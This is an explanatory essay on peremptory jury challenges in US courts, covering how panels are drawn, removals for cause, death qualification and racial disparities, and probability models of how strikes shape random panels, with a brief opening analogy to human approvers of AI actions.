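# Peremptory challenges and the shaping of randomly drawn jury panels

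## How a jury is drawn by lot and where the parties step in

A jury is a group of ordinary residents, usually twelve in a serious criminal case, who hear the evidence at a trial and decide the verdict. American courts summon people for jury service by drawing names at random from a source list, usually a register of voters and licensed drivers. In almost every American court, each side may then remove a fixed number of these people without giving a reason. This is called a peremptory challenge, or strike.

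Some arbitrations also combine a random draw with a right of removal. A computer generates a random list of names from a roster of eligible people, and the parties strike names from that list. A rule might also require an AI system to get the consent of randomly chosen people, called approvers, before it takes a given action. The jury is only an analogy for the question of who might strike approvers, but people have argued about striking jurors for seven centuries.

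### From the source list to the oath

At first, only court administrators handle the names on a county's source list, which come from records such as driver's licenses. The parties to a case take no part at this stage. *Volume and Frequency of Jury Trials in State Courts* (Hannaford-Agor and Moffett, 2023) reports that about 70% of the courts that answered a national survey use a one-step system, in which the court draws names at random and sends each person a summons and a qualification questionnaire together. The other courts send the questionnaire first, put the people who qualify on a second list, and draw again from that list when they need jurors. New York works this way, with all 62 of its commissioners of jurors on one centralized system, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *2019 Section 528 Annual Report* (2025).

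The questionnaire typically asks whether a prospective juror is an adult citizen who lives in the area and is fluent in English, and whether she has a felony conviction or a pending felony charge. If she qualifies, she can still ask the court to excuse her for poor health or financial hardship, or to postpone her service. The court makes these decisions under criteria written mostly by the legislature.

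On the appointed day, a prospective juror reports to the courthouse, where staff assign her to a panel (the older word is venire), the group sent to one courtroom for jury selection. Busy urban courts make this assignment by a further random draw because they do not know until that morning how many trials will start. Rural courts often summon people for one particular case.

The parties step in when their lawyers see the names on the panel, sometimes well in advance. In about a third of the trials surveyed in *Voir Dire Practices in U.S. Courts* (Hannaford-Agor and Moffett, 2023), lawyers had the list two or more days early, while in 27% they got it only as questioning began. During this questioning, called voir dire, the judge, the lawyers or both ask the prospective jurors about their lives, their opinions and what they know of the case. In most places the judge decides who asks the questions.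 Lawyers do most of the questioning in about half of state trials, while in federal court judges usually do it themselves.

The parties can then try to remove prospective jurors in two ways. The first is a challenge for cause, which asks the judge to remove a juror for a stated reason, such as bias. A party may make any number of these challenges, but the judge rules on each. Each party then has a limited number of strikes, which it may use at its own discretion, with one exception that the Supreme Court added in 1986. A prospective juror who is not removed may still not be needed. Those who remain are seated in the order of the randomized list until the jury and any alternates are complete, and then they swear the oath. A lawyer can therefore keep someone off a jury but cannot choose the replacement, who comes from the random draw.

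How much a lawyer knows about that replacement depends on the procedure. Under a struck procedure, the parties see and question the whole panel before they use any strikes. Under a strike-and-replace procedure, they must strike or accept jurors without knowing who would come next. Judges can often choose between the two, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont's *Jury Selection Procedure* describes one federal judge's version of the struck procedure. Courts also set the order in which the sides use their strikes. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's *Rule 24.3 Jury Selection*, the default in criminal trials is five rounds in which the government uses one strike and the defense two, after which the government has one strike left. A side that passes its turn loses that strike.

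### How many people go in and how many come out

State courts mailed an estimated 37,278,614 summonses for 125,222 jury trials in 2019, or nearly 300 per trial. Using the same survey, Halper and Kashner (2024) report in *The Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race* that more than 16 million people were qualified and available, and fewer than 1.3 million were sworn in.

The survey team scaled these estimates up from local courts that together serve 57% of the US population (Hannaford-Agor and Moffett, 2023, *Project Overview, Data and Methods*). The figure for sworn jurors comes from multiplying the number of trials by an average of 10.2 jurors. The 16 million figure is less reliable because it seems to apply the 44% yield of one-step courts to every summons in the country, although two-step courts lose people at different rates.

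Most of the loss of prospective jurors happens before any lawyer is involved. *Performance Measures for Jury Operations* (Hannaford-Agor and Moffett, 2023) reports that in one-step courts in 2019, the post office returned about 12% of summonses as undeliverable, and about 14% of those summoned never answered or never appeared. Courts then told a third of the qualified people not to come, generally because trials had been cancelled. Removing a third from 16 million leaves roughly 11 million, which agrees with the estimate in the National Center for State Courts' *COSCA issues call to action for improved treatment of jurors* (2024) of how many people report each year. Nearly a quarter of those who did report never reached a courtroom. The parties cause none of these losses, but Hannaford-Agor and Moffett warn that unchecked nonresponse often makes the pool less diverse.

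In federal courts, an average of 52 people were present at voir dire for each jury selected in the year to September 2019, according to the U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts—National Petit Juror Service*. About 11 of them were seated, and about 20, nearly twice as many, were removed by challenge. The other 20 or so were neither chosen nor challenged.

### The number of strikes

Federal law sets the number of peremptory challenges by type of trial. The criminal figures below are from the federal rule, as given in OpenJurist's *18 USC Appendix Rule 24*. The civil figure is from *Batson v. Kentucky and Federal Peremptory Challenge Law* (Berris, 2022), and the state median is from Halper and Kashner.

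| Type of trial | Prosecution or plaintiff | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Federal civil | 3 | 3 |
| Federal misdemeanor | 3 | 3 |
| Federal non-capital felony | 6 | 10 |
| Federal capital | 20 | 20 |
| State non-capital felony (median state) | 6 | 6 |

Judges can allow more strikes in some cases, such as a civil case with several parties, and there are extra strikes for alternates. The number of strikes also determines how many people a court must call. For both sides to use all their strikes, a federal felony trial with twelve jurors needs at least 28 people left after removals for cause, and a capital trial needs 52.

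The number of peremptory strikes allowed in non-capital felony cases varies widely by state. Hannaford-Agor and Moffett report a range from zero in Arizona, which has abolished strikes, to 20 per side in New Jersey. The New Jersey figure is doubtful, because Leak (2021), in *Peremptory Challenges*, reads that state's rule as giving 20 to the defense but 12 to the prosecution for a list of serious crimes, and ten to each side in other criminal cases. On either reading, New Jersey is far from the median, and the New Jersey Courts have called the state an outlier "by every measure".

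People have long disagreed about whether the two sides should have the same number of peremptory challenges. Leak counted nine states that still gave the defense more in at least some cases, down from twenty in the middle of the twentieth century. When Congress considered equalizing the federal numbers in 1977, supporters argued that the government represents the public and has as much right to a fair trial as the defendant. Opponents replied that the defendant is the one who goes to jail. They also cited surveys in which a substantial part of the public considered an indictment practically proof of guilt, which would mean that a randomly drawn panel starts out favoring the prosecution. Congress left the rule unchanged. The survey argument is the strongest in form because evidence could confirm or refute it, whereas the other two only weigh the parties' interests.

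### A jury that reflects the community and a jury without partisans

The Sixth Amendment guarantees an impartial jury, and the Supreme Court has read into it a requirement that juries come from "a representative cross section of the community". Courts try to meet that requirement by drawing people at random from a broad list. But twelve people drawn at random may include someone who has already decided the case, and a biased juror who gives careful answers in voir dire will survive a challenge for cause. Peremptory strikes are meant to remove such jurors. In *Swain v. Alabama* (1965), which Berris quotes, the Court said the function of strikes is "to eliminate extremes of partiality on both sides".

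The two aims conflict because a lawyer with no provable ground for removal has to guess, and guesses tend to run along group lines. If prosecutors believe that young people or Black people favor the defense, their strikes will make the jury less representative than the panel drawn by lot. The legal guarantee does not prevent this, since it applies to the pool from which the jury comes. McMurdie, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Arizona's Elimination of Peremptory Challenges*, find that position incoherent because they see little point in insisting on a representative panel if the parties may then work toward an unrepresentative jury. Defenders can answer that the rule against systematic exclusion still governs the list and the summons, where the state acts alone, and that strikes belong to two parties with opposing interests. The strength of that answer depends on which jurors the parties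 strike in practice.

Defenders also claim that parties accept a verdict more readily if they helped choose the jury. Hannaford-Agor and Moffett report this as a standard argument for strikes, and their survey of judges and lawyers offers a little indirect evidence. Respondents were less inclined to call the jury fair and impartial when the judge had controlled more of the questioning, which is roughly what the claim would predict. They were also less inclined to do so when the lawyers had used up all their strikes, though a difficult panel could explain both the strikes and the dissatisfaction. Both results are weak evidence because the survey asked professionals about the jurors' impartiality, whereas the claim is about whether a losing party accepts the verdict. Strikes may also reduce acceptance among people outside the case, since McMurdie and colleagues cite the objection that groups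 whose members lawyers keep striking become less willing to accept the courts and their verdicts.

### Where the strike came from

Strikes are older than the idea that a jury should represent the whole community. In medieval England the Crown could at first remove as many jurors as it liked, Leak writes, until Parliament ended the practice in 1305. The ordinance, reprinted in *Alexander's British statutes in force in Maryland* (1912), required anyone who challenged a juror for the king to "shew his Cause". Prosecutors soon got around this by asking a juror to "stand aside". The court returned to that juror, and asked for the Crown's reasons, only if it could not fill the jury from the rest of the panel, so with a large enough panel the Crown never had to give a reason. In Hansard (1979), the record of Parliament, the Attorney-General still defends this practice as the Crown's "long-accepted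 right to stand by jurors".

Defendants kept true strikes, and by 1530 they had 35 in cases of high treason and 20 in others. The first Congress copied this almost exactly in a 1790 act that gave defendants 35 strikes in treason trials and 20 in other capital trials, and gave the prosecution none. On paper these strikes were one-sided, meaning that one party could strike jurors and its opponent could not, although American prosecutors could at first ask jurors to stand aside, as English prosecutors did. Congress gave federal prosecutors a small number of strikes in 1865. In 1872 it set the numbers at five for the prosecution and 20 for the defense in capital cases, and three and ten in other felonies. Leak found nothing in the legislative history to explain those figures. The current federal criminal allotments date from 1946.

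State prosecutors acquired strikes over the same century, and seem to have done so largely before Black people served on juries. A Maryland act of 1860, in a compilation held by the Maryland State Archives, gave Baltimore's prosecutor five. By the end of the Civil War every state had granted its prosecutors some, according to a source cited by McMurdie and colleagues, though they themselves say that the power fully emerged after the war, when emancipated Black Americans could in theory serve on juries. The use of strikes against Black jurors seems to have come afterward, and it became routine in places. In 1963 the Alabama Supreme Court observed, without apparent alarm, that Black people were commonly on panels and that lawyers always struck them.

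The US Supreme Court has called the peremptory strike one of the most important rights of the accused, but it has also held repeatedly that the Constitution does not require it. Legislatures and courts that make procedural rules can therefore reduce the number of strikes or abolish them. The Constitution does restrict how strikes are used. *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) forbids prosecutors to strike prospective jurors solely because of their race, and later decisions applied the rule to defendants and civil parties and extended it to ethnicity and gender. A Batson objection is a claim that a strike was based on race or another forbidden ground. The lawyer who made the strike must then usually give a reason for it, and the judge decides whether that reason is a pretext that hides the real one.

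## Questioning jurors and removing them for cause

The Batson rule covers only strikes, and judges remove many people from a panel before the parties use any. For *Down to the Last Strike*, Kostyshak and Sukhatme (2025) collected records of jury selection in 567 non-capital criminal cases in one large Florida county between 2015 and 2017. They mainly studied how luck in the draw affects convictions, but their data also cover what happened to each panel member.

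| What happened to the prospective juror | Share of panel members |
|---|---|
| Judge removed them for cause or hardship | 30.8% |
| Prosecution had them removed for cause | 2.7% |
| Defense had them removed for cause | 2.3% |
| Prosecution struck them | 9.6% |
| Defense struck them | 11.8% |
| Nobody removed them, but the jury was already full | 22.9% |
| They sat on the jury | 20.0% |

The first three rows add up to 35.8%, compared with 21.4% for strikes. The judge's share includes both people who could not afford to serve and people who seemed unable to be impartial, so it does not measure how many were biased.

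### How voir dire runs

In that Florida county, the judge opens voir dire by describing the case and asking each prospective juror a standard set of questions about whether they can be fair. The prosecutor and the defense lawyer then question particular people further. The panel usually leaves the room while the lawyers tell the judge whom they want removed for cause. The judge may also excuse other people on her own initiative. The parties use their peremptory strikes only after these removals, and both sides have heard the same answers by then.

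An answer that doesn't persuade the judge to remove a juror for cause can still help a lawyer decide whether to use a peremptory strike. But if the judge wrongly refuses to remove a biased juror and the defendant uses a strike on that person, the defendant gives up the right to challenge the refusal on appeal, according to Cole's *An Uneven Scale* (2025). Cole traces the use of voir dire for both purposes to the mid-nineteenth century, when American practice split from English practice. States were relaxing the property requirements for jurors, and lawyers who faced more mixed panels wanted to know more about the people on them.

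Courts differ in how much they ask prospective jurors. In a minimal voir dire, the judge asks a few standard questions and relies largely on people to say whether they are biased. An extended one adds questions about specific attitudes and experiences, and some courts also use a written questionnaire. Capital trials, in which the prosecution seeks a death sentence, have some of the longest questioning. In *The Costs to Democracy of a Hegemonic Ideology of Jury Selection*, O'Brien and Grosso (2025) describe lengthy questioning in these trials about jurors' experiences of crime, the police and discrimination, and those of their friends and relatives.

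Who asks the questions may affect how candid the answers are. *Judge- Versus Attorney-Conducted Voir Dire* (1987) reports a simulation in which 116 people eligible for jury service changed their answers almost twice as often when the questioner played a judge as when he played a lawyer. The same two men took turns in both roles, so their personalities are unlikely to explain the difference. More likely, people feel pressure to give a judge the answers they think he expects. This was one small simulation, however, and real lawyers have aims other than finding out the truth. The Jury Expert's *The Ubiquitous Practice of Prehabilitation Leads Prospective Jurors to Conceal Their Biases* (2014) points out that they also use voir dire to win jurors over, and that they want to remove only people who are biased against their side.

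### Who is missing before the questions begin

The people who reach voir dire already differ from the community around them. O'Brien and Grosso studied eleven capital cases in Wake County, North Carolina, between 2008 and 2019. White people made up 76% of the panel members and about 67% of the county's residents, compared with 17% and 21% for Black people and 2% and 10% for Hispanic people. The comparison probably overstates the gap, especially for Hispanic residents, because the population figures include children and noncitizens, who cannot serve.

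Part of the gap comes from the lists from which jurors are drawn. O'Brien and Grosso write that voter rolls underrepresent people of color and that lists of licensed drivers probably do too. Many jurisdictions also disqualify people with criminal convictions, which excludes more people from groups that the police arrest more often. Cole mentions counties that summon only people who live within a certain distance of the courthouse.

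The jury researcher Shari Diamond, quoted in Common Dreams' *Throughout Country, Potential Black Jurors Face High Rejection Rates* (2015), said that Black people may also be less likely to appear when called. Courts do little to make people come. Kostyshak and Sukhatme note that some jurisdictions bring criminal charges against people who repeatedly ignore a summons, but rarely.

A defendant can challenge an unrepresentative panel under the Sixth Amendment, but the test is hard to meet. He must show that the missing people form a "distinctive" group, that the group's share of panels is not fair and reasonable given its share of the community, and that the court's selection process causes the shortfall. Some courts measure the shortfall by subtracting the group's share of the panel from its share of the population, and they disregard any difference below ten percentage points. By that measure,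 a defendant could never win a challenge over a group that makes up 9% of the population, even if the court never summoned any of its members. In Wake County, the gap for Hispanic people is only eight points, although four-fifths of the expected number were missing. In a 2010 case, the Supreme Court neither endorsed nor rejected the ten-point rule.

Hardship removes more people than anything else, at least in long trials. *Report on Wake County Jury Selection Study* (Grosso and O'Brien, 2022), an earlier report on ten of the Wake County cases, found that judges excused 38% of panel members for hardship, mostly because of work or family obligations. The two sides' strikes together removed 21%. Excusing jurors for hardship is usually a kindness, since they ask for it. But people who lose wages when they miss work, or who have nobody else to look after a child, are poorer on average, and poverty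 in the United States differs by race. O'Brien and Grosso cite the legal scholar Anna Offit, who interviewed 120 prosecutors and public defenders. She found that judges and lawyers on both sides cooperated in these dismissals and often thought they served everyone's interests, without considering how the dismissals affected the makeup of the jury.

### What counts as cause

Some grounds for removal are clear. In North Carolina, they include being related to the defendant or the victim, facing a felony charge, and having a fixed opinion about the defendant's guilt. Bias in general is much harder to define, and the Supreme Court has declined to set a test for it. In a passage that Cole quotes, the Court said, "Impartiality is not a technical conception. It is a state of mind." Trial judges therefore rely largely on their own impressions of a juror, and appeals courts reverse them only for an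 abuse of discretion. Even if an appeals court finds that the judge should have kept someone, the conviction stands unless the defendant can show that a juror who replaced that person was not impartial.

A challenge for cause requires a reason but sets no clear standard for judging it. O'Brien and Grosso argue that courts instead rely on a one-sided idea of neutrality. A prospective juror who distrusts the police or questions a criminal law often looks biased to a judge, while one who has never had trouble with the police looks neutral. Courts rarely ask whether the second juror has a bias of her own, such as not understanding what it is like to be arrested or accused.

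### Asking a doubtful juror to promise fairness

When a prospective juror admits that she may not be impartial, the judge often attempts what lawyers call rehabilitation. The judge explains that jurors must decide on the evidence and the law and asks whether she can put her opinion aside. If she says she can, she can stay on the panel.

Crocker and Kovera (2010), in *The Effects of Rehabilitative Voir Dire on Juror Bias and Decision Making*, tested whether rehabilitation brings biased jurors closer to unbiased ones, as it is supposed to. Biased and unbiased mock jurors went through either standard questioning by a judge or questioning with rehabilitation, then watched a video of a trial involving an insanity defense. Jurors who had gone through rehabilitation gave lower ratings of guilt, and it also affected their attitudes to the insanity defense and their view of the defendant's mental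 state. But the effect was similar on biased and unbiased jurors, and a similar shift in both groups leaves the gap between them about the same. In a second experiment, watching rehabilitation did not change what people thought the judge personally believed about the case, which counts against the idea that the jurors were following what they took to be the judge's opinion.

A later study, *The Impact of Minimal Versus Extended Voir Dire and Judicial Rehabilitation*, similarly concluded that rehabilitation may make jurors think they are less biased without reducing the effect of their attitudes on their decisions. It also found little use in asking jurors to identify their own biases, and recommended that lawyers be allowed to ask about specific attitudes instead.

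Some jurors do not disclose a bias because they do not know they have one or believe they can control it. Others would have to admit it in front of a judge and a room full of strangers, usually just after hearing that good jurors are fair. The Jury Expert, a magazine for trial consultants, uses "prehabilitation" to mean telling people in advance that they must set aside what they know and have experienced, and argues that this practice teaches them to hide their views. Trial consultants benefit from longer and more searching questioning, but the experiments support the magazine on this point. Together they suggest that challenges for cause remove people who are frank about their doubts and miss many who are more biased but say less.

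### Death qualification

In capital trials, where jurors decide the sentence as well as guilt, judges remove many prospective jurors whose stated views on the death penalty would prevent them from following the law. This is called death qualification. Prosecutors could once remove anyone who expressed reservations about the death penalty. They removed nearly half the panel this way in the trial that led to *Witherspoon v. Illinois* (1968), in which the Supreme Court overturned the death sentence and held that opposition alone was not enough to remove a juror.

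In 1985 the Court again widened the grounds for removal, allowing judges to remove a juror whose views would "prevent or substantially impair the performance of his duties". An opponent of the death penalty may still serve if she says clearly that she is willing to set her belief aside, so her place can depend on the same kind of promise that judges seek in rehabilitation. The defense can have jurors removed if they would vote for death in every case.

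In the eleven Wake County cases, death qualification removed 27% of Black prospective jurors (65 of 237) and 12% of white ones (127 of 1,059) for opposing the death penalty. The figure was 36% among Black women. Far fewer people, 4% of Black and white panel members combined, were removed because they would always impose death. The racial gap hardly changed when O'Brien and Grosso left out people the judge could have removed on other grounds. Prosecutors' strikes then widened the gap. Together, death qualification and those strikes removed about half of all Black women and 22% of everyone else.

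The study was part of the evidence in a legal challenge to death qualification. The trial judge rejected the challenge and raised concerns about how the researchers had presented their data. The researchers reply that their findings hold up under other analyses and that their full database is open to review. Studies elsewhere had similar results. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Forty Years After Supreme Court Upheld Death Qualification of Juries* (2026) describes a study of twelve capital trials in Duval County, Florida, where the process removed over 40% of Black women and 16% of white men. The ACLU's *Fatal Flaws* (2025) reports a survey in Solano County, California, in which 37% of Black people eligible for jury service would probably have been excluded, compared with 20% of white people.

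The process divides panels by religion as well as race. An analysis of the Wake County data, summarized by the Death Penalty Information Center, found that it removed 27% of Catholics, nearly double the average. That figure is less certain than the figures for race because Grosso and O'Brien could not determine the religious affiliation of about a third of the panel members.

The Supreme Court considered the broader objection in *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986). The defendant had presented studies showing that juries without opponents of the death penalty were more likely to convict, and argued that this made them both unrepresentative and partial. The Court ruled against him. It repeated that the cross-section requirement does not apply to the jury itself, and added that people who merely share an attitude are not a distinctive group. It also accepted that the state has a legitimate interest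 in having a single jury that can apply the law in deciding both guilt and sentence. In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that the questioning itself does harm, because people who have discussed the punishment at length before the trial are more ready to believe that the defendant is guilty.

Removing these jurors also affects the law. The Supreme Court looks partly at jury verdicts when it decides whether a punishment still fits the community's standards of decency. The legal scholar Aliza Cover, cited by O'Brien and Grosso, points out that people removed for opposing the death penalty have no part in those verdicts. A court that treats death sentences as evidence of public opinion is therefore relying on juries from which many opponents of the death penalty have already been removed.

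### Race and challenges for cause

The racial pattern extends beyond capital cases. Frampton's *For Cause* (2020) examined nearly 400 trials in Louisiana and Mississippi and concluded that challenges for cause exclude Black jurors no less than peremptory strikes do. O'Brien and Grosso report from his results that prosecutors tried to remove Black prospective jurors for cause at 3.24 times the rate for white ones in Louisiana and 6.8 times the rate in Mississippi. Black people made up about a third of the panels in both states, but prosecutors directed 58.9% of their challenges for cause at them in Louisiana and 79.5% in Mississippi, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. The Mississippi ratio covers only a small part of the removals for cause there because judges initiated most of them. Frampton found that those removals also fell disproportionately on Black jurors.

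Frampton also reexamined three cases, decided between 2008 and 2019, in which the Supreme Court found Batson violations. In each, challenges for cause had removed most of the Black prospective jurors before the prosecutor used the strikes that the Court condemned. A study of about 1,300 felony trials in North Carolina found a smaller gap, with judges 30% more likely to remove people of color for cause than to remove white people.

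Cole describes three explanations that Frampton offers for why Black jurors are removed for cause more often than white jurors. Prosecutors and judges may be applying the rules evenly, but disqualifying views may be more common among Black jurors. Prosecutors may expect Black jurors to acquit, and so press them for disqualifying answers that they do not seek from white jurors. Or judges may be more willing to grant a prosecutor's challenge to a Black juror than a defendant's challenge to a white one. Researchers cannot distinguish among these explanations using removal rates alone. They would have to compare how lawyers questioned people who began with similar answers, and which of those people the judge tried to rehabilitate.

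Requiring a valid reason for each removal may prevent arbitrary removals, but it does not keep a jury representative, even when judges apply the rule correctly. If a disqualifying view is twice as common in one group as in another, a judge who removes everyone who holds it will remove members of the first group at twice the rate of the second.

Defenders of these removals reply that some are necessary for a fair trial. Nobody disputes removing the victim's brother, and a juror who has decided never to convict, or always to vote for death, would not decide on the evidence. Justice Hugo Black, who dissented in Witherspoon, wrote that the prosecution has as much right to an impartial jury as the defendant. O'Brien and Grosso accept that some selection rules may be essential, and ask only that courts acknowledge the rules' drawbacks.

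The reply is convincing for jurors who could not follow the law, but much less so for those who merely dislike it. The Supreme Court has twice changed where the line between the two groups falls. Cole suggests that judges examine more closely whether an alleged bias is real, or give extra strikes to a party that has lost more than its share of favorable jurors to challenges for cause. Extra strikes might restore the balance between the parties, but they would remove even more of the randomly drawn jurors.

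## What a fixed number of strikes can do to a random panel

Suppose 24 people are left on a panel after all removals for cause. The court needs a jury of 12, and each side has six strikes, the median number in state felony trials. The prosecution wants to keep a particular group off the jury, and the defense never strikes a member of that group. The prosecution can then remove the entire group if the panel includes six or fewer of its members.

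How often this happens depends on the group's share of the population. The number of its members on a random panel follows the binomial distribution, which also gives the number of heads in a series of tosses of a weighted coin. If the group's share is q, the chance of exactly k members among 24 people is

24! / (k! (24 − k)!) × q^k × (1 − q)^(24 − k)

Summing this expression over k from zero to six gives the chance that the prosecution can remove them all. The table below also covers three strikes a side, as in federal civil cases, and 20, as in federal capital trials. In each column, the panel is just large enough for both sides to use all their strikes and leave 12 people.

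| Group's share of the population | Chance of no group members on a random jury of 12 | With 3 strikes a side | With 6 strikes a side | With 20 strikes a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 90% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 25% | 3% | 31% | 61% | 99% |
| 40% | 0.2% | 3% | 10% | 47% |

Small groups are often missing from juries even without strikes. Strikes make a bigger difference to a group that makes up a quarter of the population. A random jury almost always includes at least one member of such a group, but six strikes can exclude the group entirely more often than not.

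This is a worst case because the prosecution uses every strike on one group and can always tell who belongs to it. The Batson rule would forbid such strikes against a racial group but not against teachers.

Strikes have less effect when more people could reach the jury, so a court can weaken them without reducing their number. Ford (2010), in *Modeling the Effects of Peremptory Challenges on Jury Selection and Jury Verdicts*, gives the example of a panel of 60 people with 12 strikes a side. If the court seats people in a fixed order, only the first 36 can reach the jury, and each side can remove the third of them it likes least. If the court instead draws the jury by lot from everyone who survives the strikes, any of the 60 could be seated, and each side can remove only a fifth of them.

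### Why equal strikes do not cancel out

Even if the defense strikes only people from outside the group, it can fail to offset the other side's strikes. Ford tested this with a population of two types of juror, in which one side strikes only the first type and the other side only the second. If the majority type makes up 75% of the population, an average panel of 24 has 18 majority members and six minority members. With six strikes each, the defense removes a third of the majority, but the other side removes the whole minority, and all 12 jurors come from the majority.

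Actual panels vary around that average. Taking this variation into account, Ford calculated that a 75% majority would hold an average of 11.17 of the 12 seats, compared with 9.00 on a random jury. With a 65% majority the figures are 9.44 and 7.80, and with a 55% majority they are 7.18 and 6.60. Giving both sides the same number of strikes leaves the average unchanged only when the two types of juror are equally common.

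To keep the original proportions in the 75% case, the 12 strikes would have to remove nine majority members and three minority members. The side that dislikes the majority would need three times as many strikes as its opponent, and a court would have to know in advance which side that was. In *Fair Numbers of Peremptory Challenges in Jury Trials*, Kadane and Kairys (1979) offered a model for setting each side's number. In *Optimal Challenges for Selection*, Degroot and Kadane (1980) worked out how two sides with different numbers of strikes should use them.

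In an evenly divided population, strikes can make lopsided juries much more likely, even though the average jury is still evenly split. Ford calculated that with 36 strikes a side, a large but not unheard-of number, 22% of juries would have two or fewer members of one type and another 22% would have ten or more. Each of these outcomes has about a 2% chance on a random jury.

### How two well-informed sides would strike

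Ford's two types are a simplification, since most jurors are neither certain to convict nor certain to acquit. In *Optimal Jury Selection*, Brams and Davis (1978) gave each prospective juror a probability of voting to convict and treated jury selection as a game between the two sides. In *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation*, Moro and Van der Linden (2024) extended that game to a population with two groups, whose members may differ in how likely they are to convict, and used it to compare the struck procedure with strike-and-replace.

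In one model of jury selection, questioning reveals to both sides the probability that each juror will vote to convict. Both sides treat the votes as independent, and a conviction must be unanimous, so the chance that a jury convicts is the product of its members' probabilities. For example, 12 jurors with a probability of 0.9 each would convict 28% of the time. Replacing one of them with a juror at 0.5 would lower that chance to 16%. The prosecution tries to maximize this product, and the defense tries to minimize it.

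Under the struck procedure, the best strikes are easy to work out because replacing any juror with one who has a higher c always raises the product. The defense therefore strikes the people with the highest c, and the prosecution strikes those with the lowest. With a panel of 24 and six strikes a side, the people ranked seventh to eighteenth become the jury. The order in which the sides strike doesn't matter because they never want to remove the same person.

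Strike-and-replace is harder because the replacement is unknown. In the version that Moro and Van der Linden study, people come up one at a time. Brams and Davis solved this problem recursively, by working back from the simplest situations, in which few seats or strikes remain. Let V(n, d, p) be the chance of an eventual conviction when n seats are empty, the defense has d strikes left, the prosecution has p, and both sides make the best choices from then on. If both sides accept a juror, the chance of conviction becomes c × V(n − 1, d, p). If the defense strikes him, it becomes V(n, d − 1, p). The defense should therefore strike when

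c > V(n, d − 1, p) / V(n − 1, d, p)

and, by the same reasoning, the prosecution should strike when

c < V(n, d, p − 1) / V(n − 1, d, p)

Both sides accept anyone who falls between these thresholds. The defense's threshold is always higher, so here too the sides never want to remove the same person.

The thresholds change as seats fill and strikes run out. Ford gives a simpler rule of thumb: when x seats are empty and each side has j strikes left, a lawyer should strike anyone in the worst j/(2j + x) of the population. With six strikes each and 12 empty seats, that is the worst quarter. With two strikes each and two empty seats, it is the worst third, so a lawyer may strike someone late in the selection whom she would have accepted at the start. She may regret the strike if the replacement is worse. Ford quotes a legal newspaper column about a lawyer in a lawsuit against a cardiologist who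 struck a nurse and got a physician's husband, struck him and got a cardiology student, and then had no strikes left.

### A worked example with one juror

The difference between the procedures is easiest to see when the court needs only one juror and each side has one strike, so at most three prospective jurors can affect who is seated. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population. Their values of c are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and everyone else's between 0.5 and 1, so every minority member is less likely to convict than any majority member. A random draw selects a minority member with probability 0.10.

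Under the struck procedure, the prosecution removes the lowest of the three people and the defense removes the highest. The remaining person belongs to the minority only if at least two of the three do, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

For strike-and-replace, the calculation starts at the end:

- If neither side has a strike left, the next person takes the seat. The average value of c in the population is 0.7, so that is the expected chance of conviction.
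- If only the defense has a strike, it removes anyone above 0.7, which lowers the expected chance to 0.619.
- If only the prosecution has a strike, it removes anyone below 0.7, which raises the expected chance to 0.781.

These results give the thresholds for the first person. The prosecution strikes anyone below 0.619 and the defense strikes anyone above 0.781, because a side that uses its strike leaves the other side with the only one remaining.

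A minority member who comes up first is never seated, because the prosecution always strikes him. But the prosecution also strikes majority members at the lower end of their range, and in total it uses its strike on the first person 31.4% of the time. It then has no strike left to use against a minority member, and one takes the seat with probability 0.154. When the defense strikes the first person, which happens 39.4% of the time, the prosecution still has its strike, and the probability of a minority juror is only 0.046. The overall probability is 0.314 × 0.154 + 0.394 × 0.046, or just over 0.066, which agrees with the figure in Moro and Van der Linden's one-juror example.

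Minority members are more likely to end up on the jury under strike-and-replace because the prosecution cannot see which jurors will come next and sometimes wastes its strike on a majority member. Extreme jurors survive more often for the same reason. In this example the minority is exactly the tenth of the population least likely to convict, so a procedure that removes more jurors from that extreme must leave fewer minority members on the jury.

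### Twelve jurors and the choice between procedures

With 12 jurors and six strikes a side, the thresholds are too complicated to work out by hand, so Moro and Van der Linden used simulations. They counted jurors as extreme if their conviction probability was in the lowest tenth of the population. They also simulated a 10% minority whose views were extremely far from the majority's.

| Result | Random draw | Strike-and-replace | Struck procedure |
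|---|---|---|---|
| Juries with at least one juror from the lowest tenth | Over 70% | 27–29% | Under 1% |
| Juries with at least one minority member | Over 70% | 17.1% | 2.3% |

The binomial example explains the figure of under 1%. Someone from the lowest tenth can reach the jury under the struck procedure only if the panel of 24 includes at least seven people from that tenth, because the prosecution will strike six of them. The figure for minority members is a little higher because even extreme polarization leaves a few of them nearer the middle of the range.

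On these numbers, strike-and-replace is more than seven times as likely as the struck procedure to put a minority member on the jury. But it offsets only a small part of the strikes' effect, since 83% of juries still have no minority member, compared with about 28% under a random draw.

The struck procedure's advantage is more general than that of strike-and-replace. Moro and Van der Linden prove that the struck procedure is always better at excluding extreme jurors if "extreme" is defined narrowly enough, and their simulations suggest that its advantage is large in a wide range of cases. Their proof that strike-and-replace selects more minority jurors covers only a very small minority whose views barely overlap with the majority's. The simulations extend this result to larger minorities and more overlap, but the benefit is substantial only when the groups are heavily polarized. If the groups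 have similar views, a judge who adopts strike-and-replace to protect the smaller one will let in more extreme jurors while increasing minority representation only slightly.

Lawyers and judges have argued about this choice without using the mathematics. *The Best Method of Selecting Jurors* recommends the struck procedure for most jurisdictions, as do the American Bar Association's standards, and mentions the view that it can in theory produce less bias than any other method. But according to a 1994 memorandum on judges' practices, cited by Moro and Van der Linden, some judges preferred to keep lawyers from knowing who would replace a struck juror because they thought this made it harder to follow a strategy that Batson prohibits. The model supports each side with respect to its own aim.

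A 2021 version of Moro and Van der Linden's paper tries to measure the trade-off in practice. They fitted the model to records from a Mississippi court district that used a form of the struck procedure, and estimated that Black and white jurors there differed substantially in their willingness to convict. They then simulated a switch to strike-and-replace, which the district did not use, and estimated that it would raise the representation of Black jurors in trials of Black defendants by about 4 percent and lower conviction rates by about 8 percentage points. The effect on convictions seems large beside the effect on representation, probably because strike-and-replace also lets in more people of any race who are very reluctant to convict, and under a unanimity rule one of them can prevent a conviction.

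A court could also keep its procedure but allow fewer strikes. Moro and Van der Linden find that this makes juries more representative but removes fewer extreme jurors, so it involves the same trade-off.

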